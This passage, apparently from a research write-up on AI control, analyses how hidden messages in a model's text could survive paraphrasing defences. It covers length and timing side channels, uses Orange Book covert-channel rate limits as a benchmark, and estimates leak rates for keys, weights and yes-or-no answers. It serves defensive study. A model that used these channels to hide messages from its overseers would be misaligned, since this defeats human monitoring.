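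Paraphrasing leaves some of these side channels open. A paraphraser that turns long texts into long paraphrases passes on information about length, and one that forwards each text as soon as it is ready passes on information about timing. The defender can close both channels by padding every output to the same length and releasing outputs on a fixed schedule, but this adds waste and delay. Adding random delays instead has less overhead but only makes the timing channel noisier. Wang and Moulin give the example of messages hidden in the timing of data packets, where the active warden is a network that disturbs the timing. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an attacker has no side channels, so their ceiling does not cover them.

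The US Department of Defense dealt with a similar problem on shared computers in the 1980s. A program with access to secrets could signal to another program by filling up a disk or varying how long a task took. The department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, accepted that designers could not remove all such covert channels and set guidelines for their speed. It classed rates above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, as high. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but advised that systems be able to record use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

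By these figures, a single paraphrased conversation looks fairly safe. If a model writes an answer every ten seconds and 2 hidden bits survive in each, the conversation leaks 0.2 bits per second, which is acceptable but worth recording. But at Roger and Greenblatt's estimate of 3 bits per kilobyte, a whole service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would leak about 35,000 bits per second, 350 times the rate that the Orange Book called high. A receiver would have to collect text from a very large number of conversations to use all of it.

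Limiting the rate of hidden bits protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit every ten seconds, copying a terabyte of model weights would take about 2.5 million years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 43 minutes and a yes-or-no answer would take ten seconds.

For a message that short, the total leak matters more than the rate. To ensure that a receiver guesses a balanced yes-or-no answer correctly at most about 56% of the time, the defender has to keep the total below 0.01 bits. If the sender can spread the answer over 10,000 reports, each report can leak only one millionth of a bit on average.
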